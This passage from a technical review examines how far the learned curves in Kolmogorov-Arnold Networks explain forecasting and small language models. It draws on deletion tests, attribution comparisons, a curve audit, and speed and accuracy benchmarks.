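| Weather | 50 | 2.20 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Solar power | 50 | 1.44 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
| ETTm2 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | below 0.01 |
| Body sensors | 10 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the weather data, removing the top 50 curves raised the error by 0.15%. Removing 50 random curves instead had an average effect indistinguishable from zero over 50 draws. Mysore repeated the test on networks trained from three seeds, and the effect remained statistically significant for weather, solar power and ETTm2. It was not significant for the body sensors, although the single run in the table seemed to show a clear effect.

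The ranking is therefore informative, but random curves are an easy comparison. Most curves in this wide layer are nearly flat, and deleting one can hardly change anything. A harder test would compare the top curves with others of similar range that start from different inputs.

Removing only the splines of the top 20 weather curves raised the error by 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 41% of the 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ increase from deleting the curves completely. The learned shapes, which a reader sees as bends in the plots, account for a substantial part of the effect, but more than half of it comes from the fixed silu function. On ETTh1, where the model barely uses its KANs, the share was 6%. That number means little, because removing the top 50 curves there lowered the error by less than one part in 100,000.

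Mysore also repeated the deletion on KANs with random weights. The effect disappeared, so it depends on what the network has learned. When Mysore randomised only the spline coefficients, about a third of the effect remained, which again suggests that the silu part produces much of it.

### What small effects mean

The results for single curves are the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from a few plots. The weather curve with the largest range is S-shaped, and deleting it raised the error by 6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.00004%. Deleting the curve with the second-largest range, which oscillates, very slightly improved the forecasts. The third has a kink, and deleting it raised the error by 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, as much as deleting the top five together. A reader could not tell from the plots that the third curve matters more than the first two.

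Deleting a useful curve may have little effect if another curve does the same job, while deleting both may do a lot of harm. Mysore therefore also removed larger groups of curves and compared the increase in error with the increase from switching off both KANs completely, which was 6.9% for weather and 49.7% for solar power.

| First-layer curves removed | Share of the total KAN effect, weather | Share, solar power |
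|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 35.0% | 7.8% |

Someone would have to read 1,000 plots to account for even a fifth of the correction on the weather data. Some of the remaining effect comes from the other KAN, which handles the trend and has another 83,968 curves in its first layer. For solar power, where the model relies most on its KANs, their effect is spread over even more curves.

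These percentages also overstate how much the KANs improve the forecasts. Switching off the KANs after training made the forecasts 6.9% worse for weather and 49.7% worse for solar power, but a linear model trained on its own was only about 2% and 12% worse than the gated KAN. In the gated model, the KANs handled some of what the linear part could have predicted alone, so the linear part would have needed retraining to make up for their removal. Removing a part from a trained model shows how much that model relies on it, but measuring how well the task can be done without the part requires retraining, as in the knot study.

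A large contribution can also make almost no difference to accuracy. Mysore generated a series that follows one rule when its last value is positive and another when it is negative:

- after a positive value: x(t) = 0.6x(t−1) − 0.3x(t−2) + noise
- otherwise: x(t) = −0.4x(t−1) + 0.5x(t−2) + noise

With no penalty on the gates, the correction was almost half as large as the forecast, but switching off the KANs raised the error by only 0.0004, from about 0.951. This series is mostly noise, so the forecasts were probably small. On another artificial series, which alternates between two patterns every 500 steps, the correction was somewhat smaller relative to the forecast, but switching off the KANs raised the error by 0.143, from about 0.011. Anyone judging by the relative size of the correction would have picked the wrong model as the one that needed its KANs more.

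### Range against importance

A curve's range was a better guide to which curves matter than Mysore's importance score, even though the score uses data and takes later layers into account. On the weather data, removing the 50 curves with the largest range did 20 times as much damage as removing the 50 with the highest importance scores, and the ratio was even higher for smaller groups. Mysore concludes that range is itself a faithful measure of importance and uses it for the main deletion tests.

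There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, the importance score sums the forecast over all future steps before taking the derivative. If a curve raises the forecast for the first hour by 1 and lowers it for the second by 1, the changes cancel and the curve's importance is zero, although removing it would change both forecasts. Second, the score estimates how far the forecast moves, not how much worse it gets. A curve that often moves the forecast in the wrong direction can score highly even though removing it would do no harm.

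The comparison may also have been uneven. Mysore calculated importance for only 200 preselected curves, which apparently didn't include the three weather curves with the largest range. If so, the importance ranking couldn't have included them either. It is also partly circular to choose the ranking that does best in a deletion test and then present its deletion results as evidence of faithfulness. Testing the chosen ranking on datasets that weren't used to choose it would avoid this.

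Range also depends on the arbitrary scale of the hidden values. Rescaling does not change the importance score, because the derivative halves when a curve's output doubles. The success of range on the weather data is therefore an empirical result about this model and may not hold for networks whose hidden values differ more in scale.

### A series with known lags

A deletion test can show that a curve matters, but not whether the explanation names the right time steps. To test this, Mysore generated a series in which each value depends on two earlier ones:

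x(t) = 0.6x(t−3) + 0.25x(t−12) + noise

A gated KAN learned to predict the next 16 values from the last 96. Mysore then ranked the 96 inputs by how strongly the KAN part responds to them, and measured how high the two true time steps ranked. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if those two steps are the top two.

| Method | Score | True steps found in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
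| Mysore's attribution | 0.44 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 0.53 | 100% |
| Random ranking | 0.07 | 17% |

Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method that works on any neural network, did better here than the method designed for KANs. It moves the inputs gradually from a neutral baseline to their actual values and adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way. The simpler method of multiplying each input by its gradient did as well as integrated gradients.

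The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mysore's method. The rule that generates the series is linear, so the linear part of the model could learn it without the KANs. Integrated gradients covers both parts, while Mysore's method covers only the KAN correction. Mysore argues that the method's advantage is showing which curve is responsible for which lag, but the score of 0.44 comes from the KAN part as a whole, so the test provides no evidence about individual curves.

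The answer key also looks incomplete. With the 96 inputs numbered from 0 to 95, the test counts only positions 93 and 84 as correct. Those positions determine the first future value, but the second depends on positions 94 and 85, and the third on 95 and 86. A perfect explanation of a 16-step forecast would include all six positions, and the test would count most of them as errors. The scores are therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how good any one method is.

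Integrated gradients is also an imperfect standard. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tested attribution methods on artificial data with known correct explanations. On time series, no method came close to the correct explanation, and two versions of SHAP adapted to time series were barely better than chance at separating important time steps from unimportant ones.

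On the weather data, however, integrated gradients identified important inputs. Masking the five highest-ranked time steps raised the error by 104%, while masking five random ones raised it by 3% and deleting the top 50 curves raised it by 0.15%. A short explanation of these forecasts would therefore be more useful if it named time steps rather than curves. The attributions were also fairly stable across three training runs, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The correlation between their rank orders was lower, at around 0.6, because the few most important steps were consistent across runs but the order of the others varied more.

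### Other tests of KAN explanations

In *Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Time Series Classification* (2024), Barašin, Bertalanič and colleagues trained KANs on 117 datasets but examined the curves on only one, whose series have 15 time steps and belong to three classes. Their network for this dataset has shape [15,15,15,3], so it has 495 curves. The network's own importance scores were high for time steps 5, 10 and 12. SHAP also ranked steps 10 and 12 highly, but not step 5. The researchers describe the two methods as complementary and conclude that SHAP confirms the KAN's interpretability. Deleting the curves for step 5 could have shown which method was right, but they did not try this.

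Barašin and colleagues also interpret one curve for step 12. It rises to 300 for inputs between 0 and 1, where most values of the third class lie, and is negative elsewhere. They take this to mean that the network gives more weight to values in that range. But two more layers follow, so a high output from this curve could count for or against the third class.

*Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested importance scores for hidden nodes against known formulas. The standard KAN software calculates these scores from whatever data last passed through the network. For a network trained on the product xy, the score of one hidden node was 0.19 when both inputs ranged from −1 to 1, but 0.56 when they ranged from −1 to 0. Pruning by these scores may therefore delete different nodes depending on the data used.

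As an alternative, they use Shapley values, a game theory concept that also underlies SHAP. A node's Shapley value is the average change in the network's mean output when that node joins a group of others, across all possible groups. For the product, the same node scored between 0.21 and 0.27 on all three ranges they tested. When they pruned using Shapley values from the range −1 to 0, symbolic fitting recovered xy plus a constant. Pruning by the standard scores led to an entirely wrong formula, −0.01y + 0.01eˣ plus a constant. Shapley values also gave a better formula for one of the other three functions, and both methods kept the same node for the remaining two. Each comparison used a single trained network.

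The Shapley scores have weaknesses too. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is the sum of the outer curves, so under Fan and colleagues' formula a node's score is the average height of its outer curve. A node that adds 1 to half of the predictions and subtracts 1 from the rest would score zero. The scores also depend on how constants are divided between the outer curves, which is arbitrary.

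In *KANEx*, Shailya, Ravi and colleagues (2026) replaced the final layers of existing image classifiers with a small KAN and used it to make heat maps for chest X-rays. They passed the features of each image region through the KAN separately and recorded how strongly the region supported the diagnosis. To test the maps, they removed the highlighted regions step by step, put them back, and combined the changes in the model's confidence into a single score. With one type of image network, their maps scored between 9.1 and 9.8, compared with 3.1 to 5.6 for Grad-CAM, a standard gradient-based method.

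The maps, however, matched the location of disease poorly. Their overlap with boxes marking the relevant areas was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly better than the 0.06 to 0.07 of gradient-based maps for the original classifiers. A map can be faithful to a model that relies on the wrong part of the image, so the two results don't contradict each other. Shailya and colleagues attribute the improvement to the KAN's learned splines, but their method doesn't examine individual curves. An MLP could process each region in the same way, and without that comparison it is unclear whether the KAN helped improve the maps.

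## Language models: auditing 884,736 curves

The largest KAN audit described so far covers a small language model with several times as many curves as the forecasting networks. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, reconstructed every curve. They also compared the accuracy and speed of KAN layers with those of ordinary layers, since readable layers are of little use if they make a model too slow or inaccurate.

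### Curves inside a transformer

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update this list in a series of blocks. In each block, attention brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward layer processes each token's list separately and adds the result to that list. In a standard transformer, the feed-forward layer is an MLP.

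Alves and Vicente used models with six blocks, each working on lists of 384 numbers. In their standard model, each MLP turns the 384 numbers into 1,536 hidden values and combines these into 384 outputs. In the KAN version, a single spline layer connects the inputs directly to the outputs, so each output is an additive model of the 384 inputs. Each block therefore has 384 × 384 = 147,456 curves, and the six blocks have 884,736. At one second per curve, looking at all of them would take about 246 hours, or about six 40-hour weeks.

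The researchers trained this model on GuppyLM, a collection of 60,000 short exchanges with a chatbot that plays a fish. They used a grid size of 2, which gives each spline two intervals. A cubic spline on two intervals has five coefficients, and the silu term adds a sixth, so every curve in a layer is a weighted sum of six basis functions.

### Summarizing the curves

Alves and Vicente calculated each curve's height at 200 points across its grid and a small margin on either side. They then summarized the curves in three ways.

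The nonlinearity score measures how far a curve departs from a straight line:

score = ‖f − best-fitting straight line‖ / ‖f‖

Here ‖f‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared heights. A straight line scores 0, and the parabola x² between −1 and 1 scores 0.67. Alves and Vicente counted a curve as nonlinear if it scored above 0.1, and they found that 87.8% of the curves were nonlinear, with a median score of 0.281. They considered only 0.4% of the curves small enough to be inactive.

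The score also depends on any constant added to a curve. For example, x² + 1 scores only 0.22 and x² + 5 scores 0.06, although both bend exactly as much as x². This constant is arbitrary in a KAN curve, so part of the curve's score is also arbitrary.

For comparison, the researchers made similar plots for the MLP by varying one input, holding the others at zero, and recording one output. The median score of these plots was 0.268, so the KAN's curves were hardly more nonlinear than the MLP's. But an MLP plot changes shape when the other inputs change, while a KAN curve describes its connection exactly whatever the other inputs are.

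Principal component analysis looks for a few standard shapes that, mixed in different amounts, reproduce all the curves. Each curve is approximated by

f ≈ average curve + c₁ · shape₁ + c₂ · shape₂ + …

with its own values for the c's. Four shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation between curves in every layer. The main shapes were a steady rise, a lopsided curve and a bump, and the fourth added a small wiggle.

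For the last summary, the researchers tried to fit the 50 most active curves in each layer with six simple functions: a straight line, a parabola, a cubic, a sigmoid, a tanh and x · silu(x). For 93.3% of these curves, at least one function fitted with an R² above 0.99. Cubics were the most common choice. The test covers only 300 curves, or 0.03% of the total, and a good fit over a short range doesn't mean that the network has learned a cubic law.

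### Comparing trained and untrained networks

To check whether these results meant that training had found a small set of simple shapes, Alves and Vicente applied the same measurements to networks with random starting values. They also repeated the audit on BabyLM, a collection of about 10 million words that includes speech to children. It has a larger vocabulary than the fish dialogues, and the model had to predict every token instead of only the chatbot's replies.

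| Measure | Fish dialogues, trained | BabyLM, trained | BabyLM, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median nonlinearity score | 0.281 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Nonlinear curves | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive curves | 0.40% | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Top curves fitted by a simple function | 93.3% | 92.8% | 64.3% |

The two trained models gave almost the same results, but the untrained one also gave similar results on the first three measures. The silu term probably explains most of this similarity. On its own, it scores about 0.23 between −1 and 1 and about 0.34 between −2 and 2, so a curve can count as nonlinear even if its spline has learned nothing.

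The principal components also depend on the network's design. Mixtures of six functions can vary in at most six independent ways, so unsurprisingly four shapes cover almost everything. An untrained network on the fish data also reached 99.9%, and making the starting spline coefficients up to 100 times larger did not change this. In an earlier draft, Alves and Vicente reported 82.3% for the untrained network, which made the simplicity look like a result of training. They could not reproduce that figure and withdrew the conclusion.

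Training clearly improved the fits to simple functions, which rose from 64% to 93%, and the most active curves became smoother. But much of the close fit is due to the small grid. A cubic has four adjustable numbers and a cubic spline on two intervals has five, so the spline's only additional freedom is a change in its third derivative at the middle grid point. The silu term adds a little more variety.

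The measurements also hardly varied between training runs. In three runs on the fish dialogues, the share of nonlinear curves ranged from 88.25% to 88.43%. This does not show that each run learned the same curves, because an untrained network has almost the same share.

### Finer grids

Alves and Vicente next trained the model with finer grids. The table gives the results for the fish dialogues. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.

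| Grid size | Basic functions per curve | Variation covered by four shapes | Top curves fitted by a simple function | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 99.9% | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 9 | 91% | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 14 | 75% | 13.3% | 0.371 |
| 20 | 24 | 62% | 1% | 3.02 |

The simple fits mostly disappeared when the grid size rose from 2 to 5. The four shapes also covered less of the variation as the grid size increased, but coverage fell similarly in untrained networks, to 91% at grid size 5 and 65% at grid size 10. The trained network reached 75% at grid size 10, so training may have made its curves somewhat more alike.

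Alves and Vicente describe the losses at the first three grid sizes as comparable and conclude that the decline comes from the finer grid, not from poor training. This is reasonable for grid size 5 but less convincing for grid size 10, where the loss is higher than the coarse network's loss with half its curves deleted. Some of the roughness at grid size 10 may come from incomplete training, even though the researchers doubled the number of training steps. The network with grid size 20 clearly failed to train. Measuring how well simple functions fit untrained curves on finer grids would help separate the effects of training and grid size.

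In this model, the coarsest grid was best for both accuracy and readability. That may not be true of other tasks. The rapidly oscillating Bessel function in the earlier formula example needed a fine grid, and a language model with similar curves would be much harder to summarize.

### Pruning

The audit also helped identify curves the model could do without. Alves and Vicente calculated an activity score for every curve from its reconstruction, without running any text through the model, and set the least active curves to zero. Removing 20 to 25% of the curves raised the loss by less than 0.005. A rise of 0.005 lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 75.4% to 75.0%.

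The researchers ran a similar test on the MLP, removing hidden nodes that made up the same share of its feed-forward layers. They ranked the nodes by how strongly each one responded to real text. The table gives the increase in loss over each unpruned model.

| Share removed | KAN, least active | KAN, random | MLP, least active | MLP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
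| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

Both networks tolerated pruning well, so this is not an advantage specific to KANs. The activity score was still informative in the KAN, where removing a random 30% of the curves did about 25 times as much damage as removing the least active 30%. In the MLP, random pruning did no more harm than ranked pruning up to 30%. Ranking the MLP's nodes by weight size worked badly, with an increase of 0.54 at 40% pruning.

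Pruning does little to make the model easier to read. Removing a quarter of the curves still leaves more than 660,000, which would take 184 hours to view at one second each.

### From curves to behaviour

The audit gives complete access to the feed-forward layers, but it doesn't explain why the model produces any particular reply. Alves and Vicente did not trace a behaviour to specific curves, and the pruning experiment measured only the average loss over all replies. They note that tracing a behaviour would need separate experiments. For example, one could look for a small group of curves that makes the model answer as a fish, then delete the group and check whether that behaviour disappears while the model's grammar stays intact. A stronger test would keep only that group active and check whether the behaviour survives.

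The curves are hard to interpret partly because their inputs are hidden values, as in the forecasting networks. In language models, a single hidden value may also reflect many unrelated features of the text. Researchers call this superposition. A network can represent more features than it has hidden values by giving each feature its own combination of values.

A small example shows how this affects a plot. Suppose a model represents three features with two hidden values, h₁ and h₂:

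- a question: (1, 0)
- a mention of food: (−0.5, 0.87)
- a mention of water: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one feature is present at a time, the pair of values identifies it. But h₁ is −0.5 for both food and water, so any curve that starts from h₁ has the same output for both. The model can distinguish them only by adding the outputs of curves that start from h₂. Someone who examined only a curve from h₁ could not interpret its value at −0.5, however clear the plot.

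KAN layers might reduce this problem because they apply a separate function to each hidden value, which could lead training to give each value a single meaning. The audit does not test this, and an earlier network redesign with the same goal gives reason for caution. Barez and colleagues describe softmax linear units, which let a few strong nodes in a layer suppress the rest. More nodes then had a recognizable meaning, but the suppressed nodes still carried mixtures of features at low strength, which a later rescaling step could amplify again.

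The curves also cover only part of a transformer. Barez and colleagues explain how a model can continue the sequence A B C A B with C. One attention component records at each position which token came before it. Another uses this record to find the token that followed the earlier B. Researchers first identified this mechanism in a two-layer transformer that had no feed-forward layers. In a model that works this way, someone who understood all 884,736 curves perfectly would still miss the main steps.

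### The cost of separate curves

An MLP connection takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, calculate that a cubic spline on three intervals takes 204. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in their critical assessment *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, estimate that a typical KAN layer must also store about 11 times as many parameters as an MLP layer of the same shape. Alves and Vicente avoided this increase by leaving out the 1,536 hidden nodes. Their spline model had 9.8 million parameters in total, compared with 11.6 million for the MLP model.

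The amount of computation depends partly on the hardware. Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, point out that only four of a cubic spline's local bumps are non-zero at any one input. With 50 intervals, the usual count of 1,563 operations per curve includes all 53 bumps. Graphics processors, which run most neural networks, often work faster by computing all 53 than by searching for the four non-zero ones. A chip designed for KANs could compute only those four, so the amount of computation would not grow with the grid size. This could help small networks in communications equipment, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to train language models on standard processors.

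Yang and Wang studied what happens when KAN layers replace the MLPs in transformers that classify images. They used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. Ordinary spline layers did badly, and the largest network with them failed to train at all. Yang and Wang then made three changes:

- They replaced splines with ratios of two polynomials, which take about 21 operations.
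- They divided each layer's inputs into eight groups and used one function for each group.
- They chose starting values that keep the size of the signals roughly constant from layer to layer.

The table compares the accuracy of the resulting networks with that of DeiT, a standard transformer. Their training largely followed DeiT's procedure. The parameter counts are for the MLP and shared-function versions; the versions with ordinary KAN layers had more than twice as many parameters.

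| Parameters | MLP (DeiT) | Ordinary KAN layers | Shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 72.2% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| 22.1 million | 79.8% | 62.9% | 81.2% |
| 86.6 million | 81.8% | failed | 82.3% |

Yang and Wang emphasize the largest network's gain of about three percentage points over an older transformer with 79.1% accuracy. Compared with DeiT, the gain is 2.4 points for the smallest network and only 0.5 for the largest.

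Part of the benefit also comes from making the function adjustable at all. In the smallest older transformer, replacing the MLP's fixed function with a single learnable ratio of polynomials raised accuracy from 72.7% to 73.6%, while the full design reached 74.6%. Good starting values were essential, since random ones gave only 53.2%.

Sharing makes the layers practical by removing most of the curves an auditor would want to read. Each connection still has its own weight, but each layer learns only eight functions, one per group. Yang and Wang themselves describe such a layer as a specialized MLP that applies the eight functions first and then an ordinary table of weights. A six-block language model with two of these layers per block would have only 96 distinct curves. An auditor could view them in two minutes, but would then have to work out what the weights do with their outputs, which is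 the familiar problem of interpreting an MLP.

### Accuracy in small language models

Alves and Vicente also tested this design in language models, along with grouped Chebyshev polynomials, another way of sharing functions. They compared both with a standard MLP and with SwiGLU, the type of MLP that many large language models use. They trained each model, which had about 13.8 million parameters, on BabyLM from ten random seeds.

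Three tests then measured how often the models assigned a higher probability to the correct one of two options. BLiMP contains 59,875 pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, a supplement adds 5,218 pairs, and EWoK has 1,100 questions about everyday knowledge. Random guessing would score 50% on each.

| Feed-forward layer | Loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% | 50.2% |
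| Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Shared ratios of polynomials | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Standard MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% | 49.8% |

Both KAN variants have slightly lower loss than the standard MLP, and the difference is consistent across seeds. Their test scores are not consistently better. The variant with shared ratios of polynomials scored 0.7 points higher than the MLP on BLiMP, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but the MLP did best on the supplement. None of the models did better than guessing on EWoK, so those scores can't be used to rank them.

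The spline model whose curves the researchers audited performed worse than the nearly equal models in the table. On a shorter version of BLiMP, it scored about 59%, while they scored about 63%. Its loss was also about 0.25 higher. The KAN variants that performed about as well as the MLP were the ones with few separate curves.

The spline model's smaller size may explain some of the gap, but Alves and Vicente argue that it can't explain all of it, and another of their models supports this. That model also had a separate function on every connection, but computed each one with a tiny MLP instead of a spline. It had as many parameters as the standard model, but its loss on the fish dialogues was 0.286, compared with 0.277 for the standard model and 0.288 for the spline model.

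### Larger models

The researchers also trained a few larger models, once each. One was a 125-million-parameter version of the design with a tiny MLP on every connection, trained on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity was 20.96, compared with 16.58 for a standard transformer of almost the same size. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would make prediction equally difficult, so lower is better. The KAN-style model took 14.9 hours to train, compared with 13.3 for the transformer.

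For models with about 286 million parameters, they switched to shared ratios of polynomials and a broader collection of text. They measured bits per byte, a form of the loss that does not depend on how the text is divided into tokens, and CORE, a combined score on standard language tasks.

| Feed-forward layer | Bits per byte | CORE | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 0.846 | 0.154 | 508,000 |
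| Four shared functions per layer | 0.890 | 0.128 | 290,000 |
| Eight shared functions per layer | 0.903 | 0.116 | 290,000 |

All three models trained for 2,520 steps on about 1.3 billion tokens. The KAN models were less accurate than the SwiGLU model and little more than half as fast. Alves and Vicente later trained a version with four shared functions to 5,040 steps with gentler settings. This lowered its bits per byte to 0.862, which was still worse than SwiGLU after half as many steps. They did not train the SwiGLU model further, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either would eventually perform.

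These runs are too few to rule out competitive KAN language models. Another seed or better training settings might change the results, and small details matter. An early version of the software calculated the denominator of the shared functions incorrectly, and the researchers discarded all the results from it. They suggest that a convincing test would need repeated runs of at least 10,000 steps, and models of intermediate size to show whether the gap closes as models grow.

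KANs' slower speed is better established. Raffel and Chen's *FlashKAT* describes KANs as unstable to train and orders of magnitude slower than MLPs. Sharing functions reduces the gap but does not close it. Alves and Vicente's Chebyshev layer needed less than 1% more arithmetic than an MLP layer, yet ran about nine times slower on an Apple computer and 5.5 times slower on an Nvidia graphics card.

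The weight tables took about 2 milliseconds on the Apple computer, as long as they do in an MLP. Evaluating the learned functions took another 18 milliseconds, mostly because the software had to rearrange data and carry out many small operations. A standard tool for combining such operations halved the total time, and specially written software might reduce it further. Much of the extra time compared with an MLP is therefore an engineering problem, unlike the storage needed for a separate curve on every connection.

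### Results in other fields

Hou and colleagues collected results from an earlier comparison by Yu and others, which matched KANs and MLPs by number of parameters or operations. The scores for the first four areas are accuracies. The last row gives the typical error on mathematical formulas, so lower is better.

| Area | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| Images | 85.9% | 77.9% |
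| Language | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Audio | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| Formulas | 0.0074 | 0.0012 |

KANs did better only on formulas, with about a sixth of the MLP's error. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of splines, which suits mathematical functions but not the sharp edges in images or the discrete symbols of language. This is plausible, but they did not train networks to test it. Yang and Wang replaced the splines and got good results on images, which is consistent with this explanation, but they also changed the sharing and the starting values.

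Some of the criticism is overstated. In a KAN layer, the number of spline parameters is proportional to the number of inputs times the number of outputs, so doubling the inputs doubles the parameters. Hou and colleagues give this formula but also write that the number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is true of a single spline over all the inputs at once. Their estimates of training time range from 1.36 to 100 times that of an MLP, but these come from different networks and tasks, so they do not show how much slower KANs are in general.

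### Other ways to make language models readable

Barez and colleagues list KANs among several methods for building networks that are easier to interpret from the start. They see extracting formulas as the main benefit of KANs, but the audited language model has no known formula to recover.

Another approach sets most of a transformer's ordinary weights to exactly zero during training. In some of these models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain, so each node receives input from only a few others. Researchers have used them to find small groups of connected parts that carry out particular tasks. Replacing parts with their average values confirmed that these groups were necessary and sufficient for the tasks. The curve audit lacks this kind of link to behaviour. However, such models are less accurate at a given size and take much more computing power to train. Barez and colleagues report that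 the method also becomes difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers interpret an existing model instead of building a new one. They are separate networks that learn to express a trained model's hidden values as combinations of a few features. By mid-2024, researchers had applied them to models with billions of parameters. They address superposition directly, since a feature can be any combination of hidden values. However, they reconstruct the hidden values only approximately and can miss part of what the model computes.
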